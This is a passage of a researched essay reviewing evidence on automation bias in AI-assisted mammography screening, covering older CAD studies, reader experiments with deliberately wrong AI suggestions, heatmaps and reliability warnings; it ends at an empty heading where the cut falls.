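Supporters of withholding the score often cite the history of the older computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which the FDA approved for mammography in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, increased its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, and the national cost later exceeded $400 million a year. The early evidence on CAD came mostly from laboratory studies, which counted how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms.

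The first large evaluation of CAD in ordinary practice, published in 2007, covered 429,345 mammograms at 43 facilities, seven of which adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. After they adopted CAD, the recall rate at those seven rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The cancer detection rate hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. But only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the study could have missed a modest gain in detection.

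*Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) extended the comparison to more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities. With CAD, the odds that a healthy woman would get a negative result were 13% lower. Sensitivity for invasive cancer was about the same with or without CAD (odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.24), and the invasive cancers found with CAD were no smaller or earlier in stage. The researchers assumed that facilities with CAD used it for every mammogram, a limitation reported in MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011). In an editorial quoted by Imaging Technology News (2011), the statistician Donald Berry argued that any benefit was probably too small to detect even in a very large randomised study.

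Lehman and colleagues then studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists. This addressed two possible explanations for CAD's poor earlier results: that it had been used on scanned film, and that radiologists were still learning to use it.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
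| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity of the 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. The last row is the most troubling because it compares the same radiologists with and without the software, and the fall in sensitivity was statistically significant. But these radiologists read only 45,990 examinations without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers if the cancer rate matched that of the whole study. Some also used CAD at one clinic and not at another, so differences between clinics could explain part of the gap. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result.

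The American evaluations are strong evidence that CAD brought little or no benefit in ordinary practice, but much weaker evidence that it made readers miss cancers. To show that it did, supporters of withholding the score need experiments that separate the software's correct output from its errors.

### When the software left cancers unmarked

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British readers 60 cases, half of them with cancer, along with the marks from a CAD product called R2 ImageChecker. The software had correctly marked only 10 of the 30 cancers. On the other 20, it had placed either no marks or marks only in the wrong places. The readers knew the software from an earlier trial in which it had missed roughly 30% of cancers, and the researchers chose the new cases so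 that the drop in performance would be hard to notice.

The readers who saw the software's marks recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. This surprised the researchers, who had not planned a comparison with unaided reading. To check whether the cancers were just hard to see, they gave the same cases without marks to 19 other readers. This second group recalled significantly more of the women with cancer, and the difference was greatest for those whose cancers the software had failed to mark correctly.

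The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the readers without CAD may have been better at the task, although their qualifications suggest otherwise. Six of the 19 were radiologists, compared with 12 of the 20 readers with CAD. The other readers in both groups were radiographers and breast clinicians, whom the earlier trial had classed as less qualified.

Alberdi and colleagues told readers to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the marks. But the readers already had the marks on a paper copy, and they did not have to commit to a decision before consulting it. The instruction to look first evidently wasn't enough to protect them.

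Povyakalo and colleagues found a related pattern when they re-analyzed the earlier trial, in which the 50 readers had judged 180 cases both with and without CAD. The original analysis had found no significant average effect. Povyakalo and colleagues sorted the cancers by how many readers missed them without CAD, and the readers by how well they separated cancers from normal cases. CAD raised the 44 weaker readers' sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered the six best readers' sensitivity by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7) on the 15 harder ones. The software had not correctly marked most of those 15 cancers.

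With the software, the weaker group found about 32 more cancers in 1,980 readings, and the best readers found 13 fewer in 90. An average over all readers would hide both effects. But the researchers chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing the data, and they identified the best readers from their unaided sessions. Anyone who had a lucky unaided session would tend to do worse the next time, with or without software. Povyakalo and colleagues think this mattered little, because their measure of skill was only weakly related to the number of cancers a reader found. The group of best readers had only six members, so the result still needs confirmation.

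### How much of the failure belongs to the old software

People who favour showing the score reply that CAD was far less accurate than current software and produced many more false marks. R2 ImageChecker placed about two marks per case on average. In the British trial it marked 59% to 77% of the cancer-free cases, depending on the set. At Johns Hopkins, Transpara placed a little over a third of healthy women in the bands that receive marks.

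Lehman and colleagues calculated that even if computer-aided detection (CAD) raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, a radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found.

In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without software that marked 82% of the cancer-free ones. With CAD, they recalled 24% of the healthy women, up from 17%, and the false marks explain this increase well. They also identified cancer in 42% of readings of cancer cases, up from 32%. The 31 cancers were all interval cancers, and the software marked only about half of them. So even poor software sometimes helped readers find more cancers.

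False marks probably also explain much of CAD's failure to find more cancers in practice, because a radiologist who dismisses thousands of them will dismiss some correct marks too. CAD also helped less than current software does with judging a lesion. It marked places on the image, and its designers did not intend it to show how suspicious a finding was. In the Dutch eye-tracking study, readers had looked at most of the cancers they missed, and a mark without a score does little to change the mind of someone who has already looked.

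But false marks aren't the only problem with CAD. In Lehman and colleagues' data, radiologists recalled no more healthy women with CAD than without it, and they still found no more cancers. Readers can also miss a cancer on a mammogram with no marks because they trust the absence of marks, and more accurate software gives them more reason to trust it.

The harm from missing marks is the share of cancers that the software misses multiplied by the extra share of those that readers miss as a result. Suppose old software misses 30% of cancers, and readers miss an extra 10% of those because they are unmarked. Readers then miss an extra 3 cancers in 100. If new software misses only 10%, but readers trust it so much that they miss an extra 30% of those, they also miss an extra 3 in 100. The new software would still help with many more of the cancers it marks, so its overall effect should be better,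 but accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that the harm from missing marks will shrink. The Dutch follow-up experiment, in which current software made readers less accurate on cases it had scored badly, suggests that this harm still exists.

*Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reported a trial of 31,057 women that compared one reader using CAD with two readers. The detection rates were almost the same, so the software did about as much for cancer detection as a second person. The American studies, which mostly compared one reader using CAD with one reader working alone, did not find that benefit. The history of CAD therefore doesn't show that marks always fail. It also provides little evidence about anchoring, because CAD did not put a score beside its marks.

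### What supporters of withholding propose

The simplest proposal is for the reader to examine the images before opening the software's output. Pesapane calls this order "a clinical decision, not an interface preference" and the cheapest available protection against anchoring. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) recommends a similar approach called "calibrated reliance", in which the clinician forms a hypothesis first, treats the software's output as one piece of evidence, and checks any disagreement. Sánchez presents this as a conceptual framework and doesn't claim to have shown that it improves outcomes.

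A stricter version would hide the output until the reader has entered a decision. The British readers who were only told to look first could consult the marks at any time, and a locked display would prevent that. It would also record each first impression, so a clinic could count how often readers changed a correct decision to a wrong one, and how often the reverse. Pesapane suggests that readers write one line whenever they overrule the software or defer to it, so that after a year the department knows where the software fails on its own patients. The main drawback is time, because readers who must finish an unaided search can't go faster on low-risk examinations and then have to look at the output as well.

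Another design gives readers information only where they ask for it. The workstation in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* lets readers select a spot on the image, and shows a finding and its malignancy rating only if the software detected something there. The rest of the image stays unmarked whatever the software found, so the absence of marks gives readers no reason to stop searching early. However, this design can't alert readers to a cancer they never looked at, and the rating can still anchor their judgment.

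The most complete way to keep the score from influencing the readers is to use the software as a separate reader, as the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study did. In the invented example, two unaided readers both missed 40 cancers in 1,000. If the software missed a tenth of those, all three would miss only 4. The real number would be higher, because software and people tend to find the same cancers difficult. The radiologists in the consensus meeting would also have to judge cases that neither reader had found suspicious, and they could hardly do so without seeing where the software had marked the image. Seeing the marks would expose them to the same influence that the first two readers had avoided.

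## Whether experience protects readers from a wrong category

Readers who see the software's output before judging the images have to reject it themselves when it is wrong. If experienced radiologists could do this reliably, a screening programme could show the output to senior readers and withhold it only from trainees.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this in Cologne with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned a BI-RADS category to each mammogram with the help of a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. In fact, the researchers chose every suggestion themselves. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

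| Readers | Average time reading mammograms | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct AI suggestions, the three experience groups did about equally well. With wrong ones, the very experienced readers did best but still chose the wrong category more than half the time. Dratsch said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that the effect on highly experienced readers was surprising. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, even the "moderately experienced" group had read mammograms for only about a year. The experiment therefore mostly compares 22 near-beginners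 with five experts.

The groups also differed when the suggested category was too high, with experience helping readers resist it. On a measure of how far ratings leaned towards the suggestion, inexperienced readers averaged 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2. A suggestion that is too low is more dangerous in screening, because it can lead a reader to drop a correct suspicion of cancer.

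Inexperienced readers gave their confidence in their own ratings a median score of 2 out of 10 and the accuracy of the supposed AI a median of 9, although it was right on only 38 of the 50 mammograms. Dratsch and colleagues suggest that low self-confidence may make these readers more likely to follow wrong advice. Deferring to the AI is also reasonable for readers who believe it is much more accurate than they are.

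### Help and harm in the same gap

Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones. This gap of about 60 percentage points combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The experiment had no unaided condition, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody knows how accurate these readers would have been on their own.

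Unaided readers often disagree with experts about the exact category. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten Romanian radiology residents matched the category chosen by two experts in only 46.6% of unaided readings. Radiologists with more than ten years' experience also found the task hard, with a macro-F1 score of 51% without software in *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). Macro-F1 gives rare categories as much weight as common ones, so this score isn't directly comparable with the residents' agreement rate.

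A simple model gives a rough idea of how the Cologne gap might divide. Suppose a reader adopts the suggestion in a share *a* of cases and otherwise gives the answer they would have given alone, which is correct with probability *u*. For inexperienced readers:

- right suggestion: *a* + (1 − *a*) × *u* = 79.7%
- wrong suggestion: (1 − *a*) × *u* = 19.8%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *a* = 59.9%, so in this model the gap is simply the share of suggestions that readers adopt. The second line then gives *u* = 49.4%, close to the Romanian residents' unaided result. The same calculation for all three groups gives:

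| Readers | Suggestions adopted | Correct if reading alone | Gain from a right suggestion | Loss from a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 60% | 49% | 30 points | 30 points |
| Moderately experienced | 57% | 57% | 24 points | 32 points |
| Very experienced | 37% | 72% | 10 points | 27 points |

On these figures, very experienced readers deferred much less often, yet wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy almost as much, because more of their own answers would have been correct. They also had less to gain from correct suggestions. These estimates assume that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others and that readers adopted right and wrong suggestions equally often. The second assumption is false if experienced readers can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

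The model also suggests that flawed advice can help on balance. At the measured rates, an inexperienced reader would categorise about 25 of the last 40 mammograms correctly with the advice and about 20 without it. A very experienced reader would get 28 or 29 right either way. Someone who copied every suggestion would get 28, so the less experienced groups would have done better that way.

### A wrong category is not a missed cancer

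The Cologne percentages in the table count every departure from the correct category equally as an error, but many of these errors make no difference to the woman. Confusing a 1 with a 2 still leaves her in routine screening, and categories 4 and 5 both mean that the finding is suspicious enough to consider a biopsy. But changing a 2 to a 4 causes a needless recall, and changing a 4 to a 2 may mean a missed cancer.

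After seeing software output, the Romanian residents changed the category in 216 readings. In 145 of these, about two thirds, they crossed the line between categories 2 and 3, where further work-up begins.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, measured category and management separately. Twenty residents in Ankara read written reports, without images, of 15 fictional breast cases, each with a supposed AI estimate of the risk of malignancy. For each case, half the residents received an estimate that fitted the case and half received one that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

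In malignant cases where the estimate fit, early-stage residents chose the right category group only 44% of the time but the right management 92% of the time, so they often investigated a cancer properly despite mislabeling it. When the estimate was misleadingly low, these figures fell to 16% and 48%.

The Cologne percentages therefore can't be converted into a number of missed cancers. Measuring missed cancers would require an experiment in which readers decide whether to recall women whose diagnosis has been established by biopsy or follow-up.

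### What the planted errors do to the result

In the main Cologne set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Sánchez judges this far above the error rate of software in clinical use, and notes that the readings had no consequences for patients. He concludes that the experiment shows readers are susceptible to wrong advice but doesn't measure how large the effect is in routine screening.

The experimental conditions could bias the result in either direction. The high error rate may make readers more suspicious once they notice several bad suggestions, in which case the experiment understates how readily they would follow a rare error from software they had trusted for years. But readers who know that no patient depends on their answer may check less carefully than they would at work.

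The total harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If wrong suggestions lower accuracy by 30 percentage points, as in the model for inexperienced readers, a 30% error rate produces 9 extra wrong categories per 100 mammograms. A 3% error rate would produce about one, unless readers became more trusting.

Whether a 30% error rate is realistic depends on what counts as an error. It may be realistic for software that suggests an exact BI-RADS category. The software in *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* had a macro-F1 of only 53%, slightly better than the senior radiologists' 51%. Only some of these errors matter for recall.

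Experienced readers may also find simulated software errors easier to reject than the ones they would meet in a clinic. Real software tends to fail on cancers that readers find hard too, as Povyakalo and colleagues found in the British trial of older software. In a simulation, a researcher can attach a wrong category to any mammogram, including one where the right answer is obvious to an expert.

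The Cologne readers saw a suggested category on the same scale they were using, so they could copy it directly. Transpara and Lunit's software display scores and marks instead, and a reader has to turn a region score of 62, for example, into a decision. The experiment is therefore better evidence about software that proposes a category than about the displays most common in screening research.

### Residents who revised their own readings

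Cîrlig and colleagues used real software, Gleamer's BreastView, which marks suspicious areas and rates suspicion as none, low, medium or high. The ten residents had 3 to 12 months of training in breast imaging. They read 112 examinations of women who had come for diagnostic mammography, about half of them without symptoms, and gave each breast a category and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they saw the same images with the software's output and their own first answers, and could change the category or the confidence rating.

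They changed the category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%. Changes of category mostly followed the software:

| Software's output | Readings | Category raised | Category lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No findings | 1,460 | 12 | 67 |
| Low suspicion | 70 | 1 | 5 |
| Medium suspicion | 370 | 49 | 16 |
| High suspicion | 330 | 63 | 3 |

The residents had to choose one of three reasons for each change. Of the 216 changes of category, they attributed 79 to the software highlighting something they had overlooked and 70 (just under a third) to trusting the software over their own first judgment. They gave other or unclear reasons for the remaining 67.

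In another 325 readings, the residents changed only their confidence, and for 83% of these they gave trusting the software over their own judgment as the reason. This figure may overstate deference, because the form had no option for "the software agreed with me" and many of these residents may only have felt reassured.

Of the 216 revisions, 131 moved the category closer to the experts' and 80 moved it further away. Exact agreement with the experts barely rose, from 46.6% to 47.6%. But for breasts that the experts had placed in category 4 or 5, the share that residents also placed there rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, with no loss of agreement on the others. The software thus seems to have helped most with the breasts for which the right category mattered most. These results don't prove that the residents found more cancers, because the standard was the experts' opinion.

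Residents' confidence rose much more clearly than their accuracy. They became more confident in 372 readings and less confident in 57, and the share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%. A resident who becomes surer of a wrong answer is less likely to ask a colleague for help.

Residents also changed the category more often when they had been less confident, in 27.0% of readings where they had first rated their confidence at 2 but only 3.6% of those where they had rated it at 5. This fits Dratsch and colleagues' explanation for the inexperienced readers in Cologne. It would also happen if people reconsidered their least certain answers on a second look, with or without software.

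Cîrlig and colleagues didn't include a second reading without software, so they can't tell these explanations apart. They also didn't deliberately include wrong suggestions, which would have let them measure automation bias directly. The residents could see their own first answers, which may also have discouraged them from making changes.

Residents responded very differently. One changed 31 categories, raising 23 of them, while another changed 30 and lowered 23. Months of training can't explain much of that difference, because all the residents were near the start of their training.

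### Where senior readers held firm

In other experiments with mammograms, experience weakened the effect of wrong AI output in some cases but did not eliminate it in any. In Milan, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the least experienced readers followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference by mammography experience among 92 radiologists. In the re-analysis of the British trial, the six best readers were the ones whose performance on hard cancers fell most.

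Two experiments outside mammogram reading came closer to showing that experience fully protects readers. In one, in Ankara, advanced residents, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, chose the right management in 90.7% of cases when the AI estimate was correct and 89.3% when it was wrong. Early-stage residents fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. The advanced residents also recognised the wrong estimates. Their median confidence in the AI was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, while early-stage residents' confidence dropped only from 4 to 3.

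This is the clearest evidence that training can help people judge the advice itself. But the written reports already described the findings, so the residents didn't have to find or interpret anything in an image. The wrong estimates were also far from the truth. A low risk estimate obviously contradicts a description of a typical cancer, but a reader looking at a faint asymmetry may see no such contradiction.

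Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists in Munich examine 20 scans of brain arteries for aneurysms (bulges in the artery wall), once with software and once without. The Cologne experiment had no unaided condition. The researchers examined the cases where the software had marked a harmless artery.

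Inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 such readings without the software, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, not a statistically significant change, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The inexperienced readers also gained most from correct marks, as their sensitivity for real aneurysms rose from 69% to 100%.

Each group had only three readers, so a modest effect on the experts could have gone unnoticed. The experiment also tested only false marks, not missed aneurysms. The very experienced readers were certified neuroradiologists, so they were specialists in the task as well as having many years of practice. Two of the nine readers said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Experience can't remove that pressure, which may be stronger in a clinic than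 in an experiment.

### Separating years of practice from skill in judging the software

A reader can resist wrong advice by ignoring advice in general. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* cites earlier research in which experienced users were less likely to change their minds, and notes that they may therefore benefit less from the software. It is better to use the suggestion when it improves on the reader's own answer and ignore it when it is wrong, which Dratsch and colleagues describe as ideal in Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*.

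The Cologne results fit either description of the very experienced readers. Which one is right depends on how well they would have done unaided:

| Assumed unaided accuracy | Own errors corrected after a right suggestion | Own correct answers abandoned after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 24% |
| 72% | 37% | 37% |
| 80% | 12% | 43% |

In the first row, the readers are good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. In the second they can't tell at all, and in the third they accept wrong advice more readily than right advice. (The calculation assumes that nobody abandons a correct answer when the suggestion agrees with it.)

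A better experiment would measure both percentages directly. Junior and senior readers would read the same mammograms with and without real software, in an order that varied between readers, and decide each time whether to recall the woman. The wrong outputs would be the software's own mistakes, and biopsy or follow-up would determine who had cancer.

Researchers can assign readers to learn about the software, though they can't assign them 15 years of practice. Half of the juniors and half of the seniors would train on several hundred cases with the software's output and the final diagnosis. The others would train on the same cases and diagnoses without the output. Both groups would get the same practice with mammograms, but only the first would learn where the software tends to fail. Everyone would then repeat the test on new cases.

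If the software training made both junior and senior readers less likely to abandon correct answers, but no less likely to accept useful corrections, then a department could teach readers to judge the software without waiting for years of practice. If seniors still kept their correct answers more often than juniors with the same training, on cases that both had judged correctly unaided, then experience itself would offer some protection.

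Such an experiment would need many more readings than the Cologne experiment, in which the very experienced group made only 60 readings with a wrong suggestion. If the software were wrong in 5% of cases, each reader would need to read 400 mammograms to encounter 20 errors.

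## Whether explanations, warnings or a first unaided reading reduce the pull

Thomas Dratsch, who led the Cologne experiment, told RSNA about three possible ways to reduce automation bias: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Other researchers suggest adding a heatmap of the image regions behind the AI's suggestion, or having readers judge the images before they see the AI's output. Two experiments with mammograms tested some of these remedies, and their results on heatmaps conflict.

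### Ninety-two radiologists and a button

In an online experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 92 radiologists, about a third from Europe and the rest from Iran, each gave a BI-RADS category to each breast on the same 15 mammograms, making 2,760 decisions in all. The researchers told the radiologists that a real AI system would support them, but had made up the suggestions themselves. Eight of the 30 suggestions (27%) were wrong, four too high and four too low. Six of these were off by one category, and two were off by two categories. The radiologists had to click a button to see a suggestion, so the researchers could record whether and when they looked.

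The radiologists opened the suggestions for 84% of the mammograms. They chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. They mostly erred in the same direction as the suggestion, and their errors were largest for the two breasts where the suggestion was two categories off. Radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion and still answered correctly took 89 seconds per mammogram, compared with an average of 79.

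More than half of these radiologists read fewer than 10 mammograms a week, 71% had never used such software, and they worked on their own monitors, which may not have shown fine calcifications. Specialists with better monitors might have followed fewer of the software's wrong suggestions.

### How accurate the suggestions must be

These results give a rough estimate of how accurate software must be before its suggestions help. If a share *a* of the suggestions is right, the percentage of correct decisions by readers who open them is:

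78*a* + 28(1 − *a*) = 28 + 50*a*

In the experiment, 73% of suggestions were right, and for that share the formula gives an accuracy of 65%, the same as the observed accuracy. Readers who left the suggestion closed were correct 61% of the time. The formula gives 61% when *a* is 0.66, so on these figures the software helps only if more than about two thirds of its suggestions are right. A right suggestion raised accuracy by 17 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 33, so it took about two right suggestions to offset each wrong one.

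The comparison is imprecise because readers chose when to look at the suggestion. Many of the correct decisions made without it involved breasts that were clearly normal or clearly abnormal. If readers skipped the suggestion mainly when the answer was obvious, 61% overestimates their unaided accuracy on the whole set, and less accurate software would still help. But readers who skipped it may have been rushing, and decisions made in less than the average time were less accurate, so 61% could be too low. The break-even point would fall to 0.44 if the true unaided accuracy were 50%, and rise to 0.84 if it were 70%.

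In about half of the cases where readers skipped the suggestion, they had opened a heatmap, so they were not unaided. The formula also assumes that readers would respond the same way to software of any accuracy, but they may trust more accurate software more.

### Explanations and videos that made no clear difference

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues randomly divided the radiologists into seven groups and used three of them to test explanations. One group saw only the suggestion, another could also open a heatmap, and the third could open a heatmap and a chart of case attributes. The chart showed how far features such as the shape, margin and density of a mass had supposedly pushed the suggestion towards benign or malignant.

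The other four groups received all of these explanations and were used to test the effect of attitudes toward AI. Before starting, one group watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, another watched one about its weaknesses, a third watched one covering both, and the fourth watched nothing.

The researchers found no significant difference in errors among the three explanation groups or among the four attitude groups. This is weak evidence about the case attributes, because readers opened the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. They opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where heatmaps were available, usually before the suggestion.

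The experiment was large enough to detect a big effect of heatmaps but not a small one. If heatmaps had halved the error rate after wrong suggestions, from 72% to 36%, overall accuracy would have risen by nearly 10 points. Assuming the seven groups were about equal in size, each made roughly 400 decisions, which would probably have been enough to detect a difference that large. A gain of 3 or 4 points could easily have been missed.

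The failure of the warning video is less surprising, because readers learned from it that AI can be wrong, but not on which mammograms. A reader who becomes more sceptical of every suggestion will reject right ones as well as wrong ones, and the radiologists in this experiment were already wrong 70% of the time when they disagreed with a suggestion.

### Six radiologists in Milan

Filippo Pesapane's team at the European Institute of Oncology got a very different result with heatmaps. The experiment appeared in *European Radiology* in 2026, and AuntMinnieEurope describes it in detail. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammography examinations, half of which showed cancer, in three sessions at least a month apart. They had no software in the first session, its recommendations in the second, and both recommendations and heatmaps in the third.

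The software gave recommendations similar to BI-RADS categories. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of these by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. They showed the recommendation before the radiologist's decision in some cases, and in others after an initial reading that the radiologist could then revise.

The table shows how often readers followed the altered advice. The figures for moderately experienced readers are the totals minus the figures for the other two groups.

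| Readers | Advice shown first | Advice shown after an initial reading |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 41.7% (25 of 60) | 38.3% (23 of 60) |
| Moderately experienced | 36.7% (22 of 60) | 35.0% (21 of 60) |
| Most experienced | 30.0% (18 of 60) | 28.3% (17 of 60) |
| All six | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 33.9% (61 of 180) |
| All six, with heatmaps | 17.8% (32 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

More experienced readers followed wrong advice less often in both orders, but with only two readers in each group, the gap could reflect individual differences. Heatmaps coincided with a much larger change. The rate with advice shown first fell to 20.0% among the least experienced readers, while the most experienced still followed about one wrong recommendation in six. Accuracy on the examinations with unaltered advice was 86.2% in the unaided session and 90.1% in the session with heatmaps.

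The published analysis suggests a smaller benefit than the raw percentages do. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following wrong advice shown before the initial reading were 0.56 times as high with heatmaps as without them (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). Applied to a starting rate of 36.1%, that gives about 24%, a fall of a third instead of a half. For advice shown after an initial reading, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.61, which also gives about 24%.

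IEO's *Informativa integrativa ai sensi dell’art 14 del Regolamento UE 679/2016*, a notice for patients about what appears to be the same study, describes six radiologists reading 100 mammograms each and does not mention heatmaps. They may have been left out because the notice is a short public summary. But if the researchers added the heatmap session later, its result deserves more caution than a comparison planned from the start.

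The notice also reverses the published study's names for the two biases, using "anchoring" for the effect when the advice comes first and "automation bias" when it comes second. The Milan figures are therefore best compared with other research by order of display rather than by label.

### Why heatmaps seemed to help in only one experiment

The most likely explanation is that Milan's heatmaps contradicted the wrong advice. The researchers used Grad-CAM, a common method that works backwards from a neural network's prediction to find the image regions that contributed most to it. They changed the recommendation, but AuntMinnieEurope does not mention any change to the heatmaps, which were probably still based on the original prediction.

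If the network put a spiky mass in category 4 and the researchers changed the recommendation to 3, the heatmap might still show a bright patch over the mass. That mismatch would give the reader a reason to look again. If the network itself underrated the mass, the recommendation and the heatmap would both come from the same mistaken calculation. The heatmap might then be faint or highlight another part of the breast, and the reader would get no such warning. If such mismatches alerted readers in Milan, the experiment overstates how well heatmaps protect readers against real software errors.

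A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps in the 2023 experiment by hand, choosing the area most likely to look pathological. Red meant a high probability of malignancy, yellow a low one and green none. The heatmaps' stated purpose was to help readers understand the process behind each suggestion, so the radiologist may have coloured them to fit the suggestion even when it was wrong. Even an accurate heatmap would have helped little with most of the errors, because a reader who knows where a lesion is must still decide whether it belongs in category 3 or 4.

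The order of the Milan sessions could also explain much of the improvement. Every reader saw the heatmaps last, after reading the same 200 examinations twice. By then they had more practice with the cases and had seen dozens of odd recommendations, which may have made them more sceptical. A month's gap makes individual mammograms harder to remember, but readers would still know that the software is sometimes wrong. The researchers would have needed another group that saw the recommendations twice without heatmaps to separate these effects from the effect of the heatmaps.

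Grad-CAM may also point readers to the wrong place. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of explanation methods, including one that compared heatmaps with boxes radiologists had drawn around lesions. In that study, Grad-CAM scored 0.41 on a test of whether the heatmap's strongest point falls on the lesion, and two related methods scored 0.30 and 0.35. The scores hardly changed when the researchers counted only cases that the network had correctly classified as cancer. In other studies, methods designed more specifically for mammograms scored higher on similar tests, at 0.56 and 0.64.

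None of the 14 studies tested whether explanations changed readers' decisions. If Milan's heatmaps were about as accurate as those in the comparison, more than half would have highlighted an area other than the lesion. They could still have helped by making readers slow down and look again, but in that case a simple request to check the image might work just as well.

Conti and colleagues, from the same Milan institute, expect explanations to help radiologists understand how the software reaches its assessments and rely on it more sensibly. Pesapane is more cautious, despite his own result. He tells residents that a heatmap shows "where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He recommends using it as a prompt to look again and never as reassurance. His advice fits the evidence better, because a heatmap that agrees with the recommendation does not independently confirm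 it.

### Warnings about particular examinations

A warning should be more useful if it identifies the cases where the software is unreliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system of this kind, which Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues presented at a radiology conference. The system classifies the software's predictions as reliably positive, reliably negative or uncertain, and advises radiologists to rely on their own judgment when a prediction is uncertain.

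The break-even calculation shows how this could help. Suppose 73% of the software's suggestions are right overall, but only half are right in an uncertain zone that covers 30% of cases. About 83% of the suggestions outside that zone must then be right. On the 2023 figures, readers would be correct 61% of the time in the uncertain zone if they ignored the software there, and nearly 70% of the time elsewhere. Their overall accuracy would be 67%, compared with 65% if they opened every suggestion. The gain is small here because even the suggestions labelled reliable are often wrong. Readers might also follow those errors more readily because of the label.

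The reported results are much better than this example would suggest:

| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard software | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| Software with reliability zones | 95.0% | 94.6% |

Negative predictive value is the share of women judged negative who don't have cancer. For unaided readers it was 66.4%, so about a third of the women they judged negative had cancer, which means the test set contained a very high proportion of cancers. In the Norwegian screening data, fewer than 2 in 1,000 women who were not recalled had cancer. The improvement from 66% to 95% therefore can't carry over to ordinary screening, where negative predictive value is already above 99%.

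The experiment may also have been small. The three sensitivities exactly match 37, 44 and 57 correct answers out of 60, although larger totals are possible. Differences in specificity and in the area under the curve (AUC) were not statistically significant. A small sample could explain why, surprisingly, such a large gain in sensitivity didn't produce a clear gain in AUC.

Bahl told Hall that the approach could support "more selective rather than uniform reliance on AI", but that it needs larger reader studies and tests in varied screening populations. Those studies should report separately on the cancers the system labels reliably negative because, although these would be rare, readers would have the least reason to look for them.

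### Reading first

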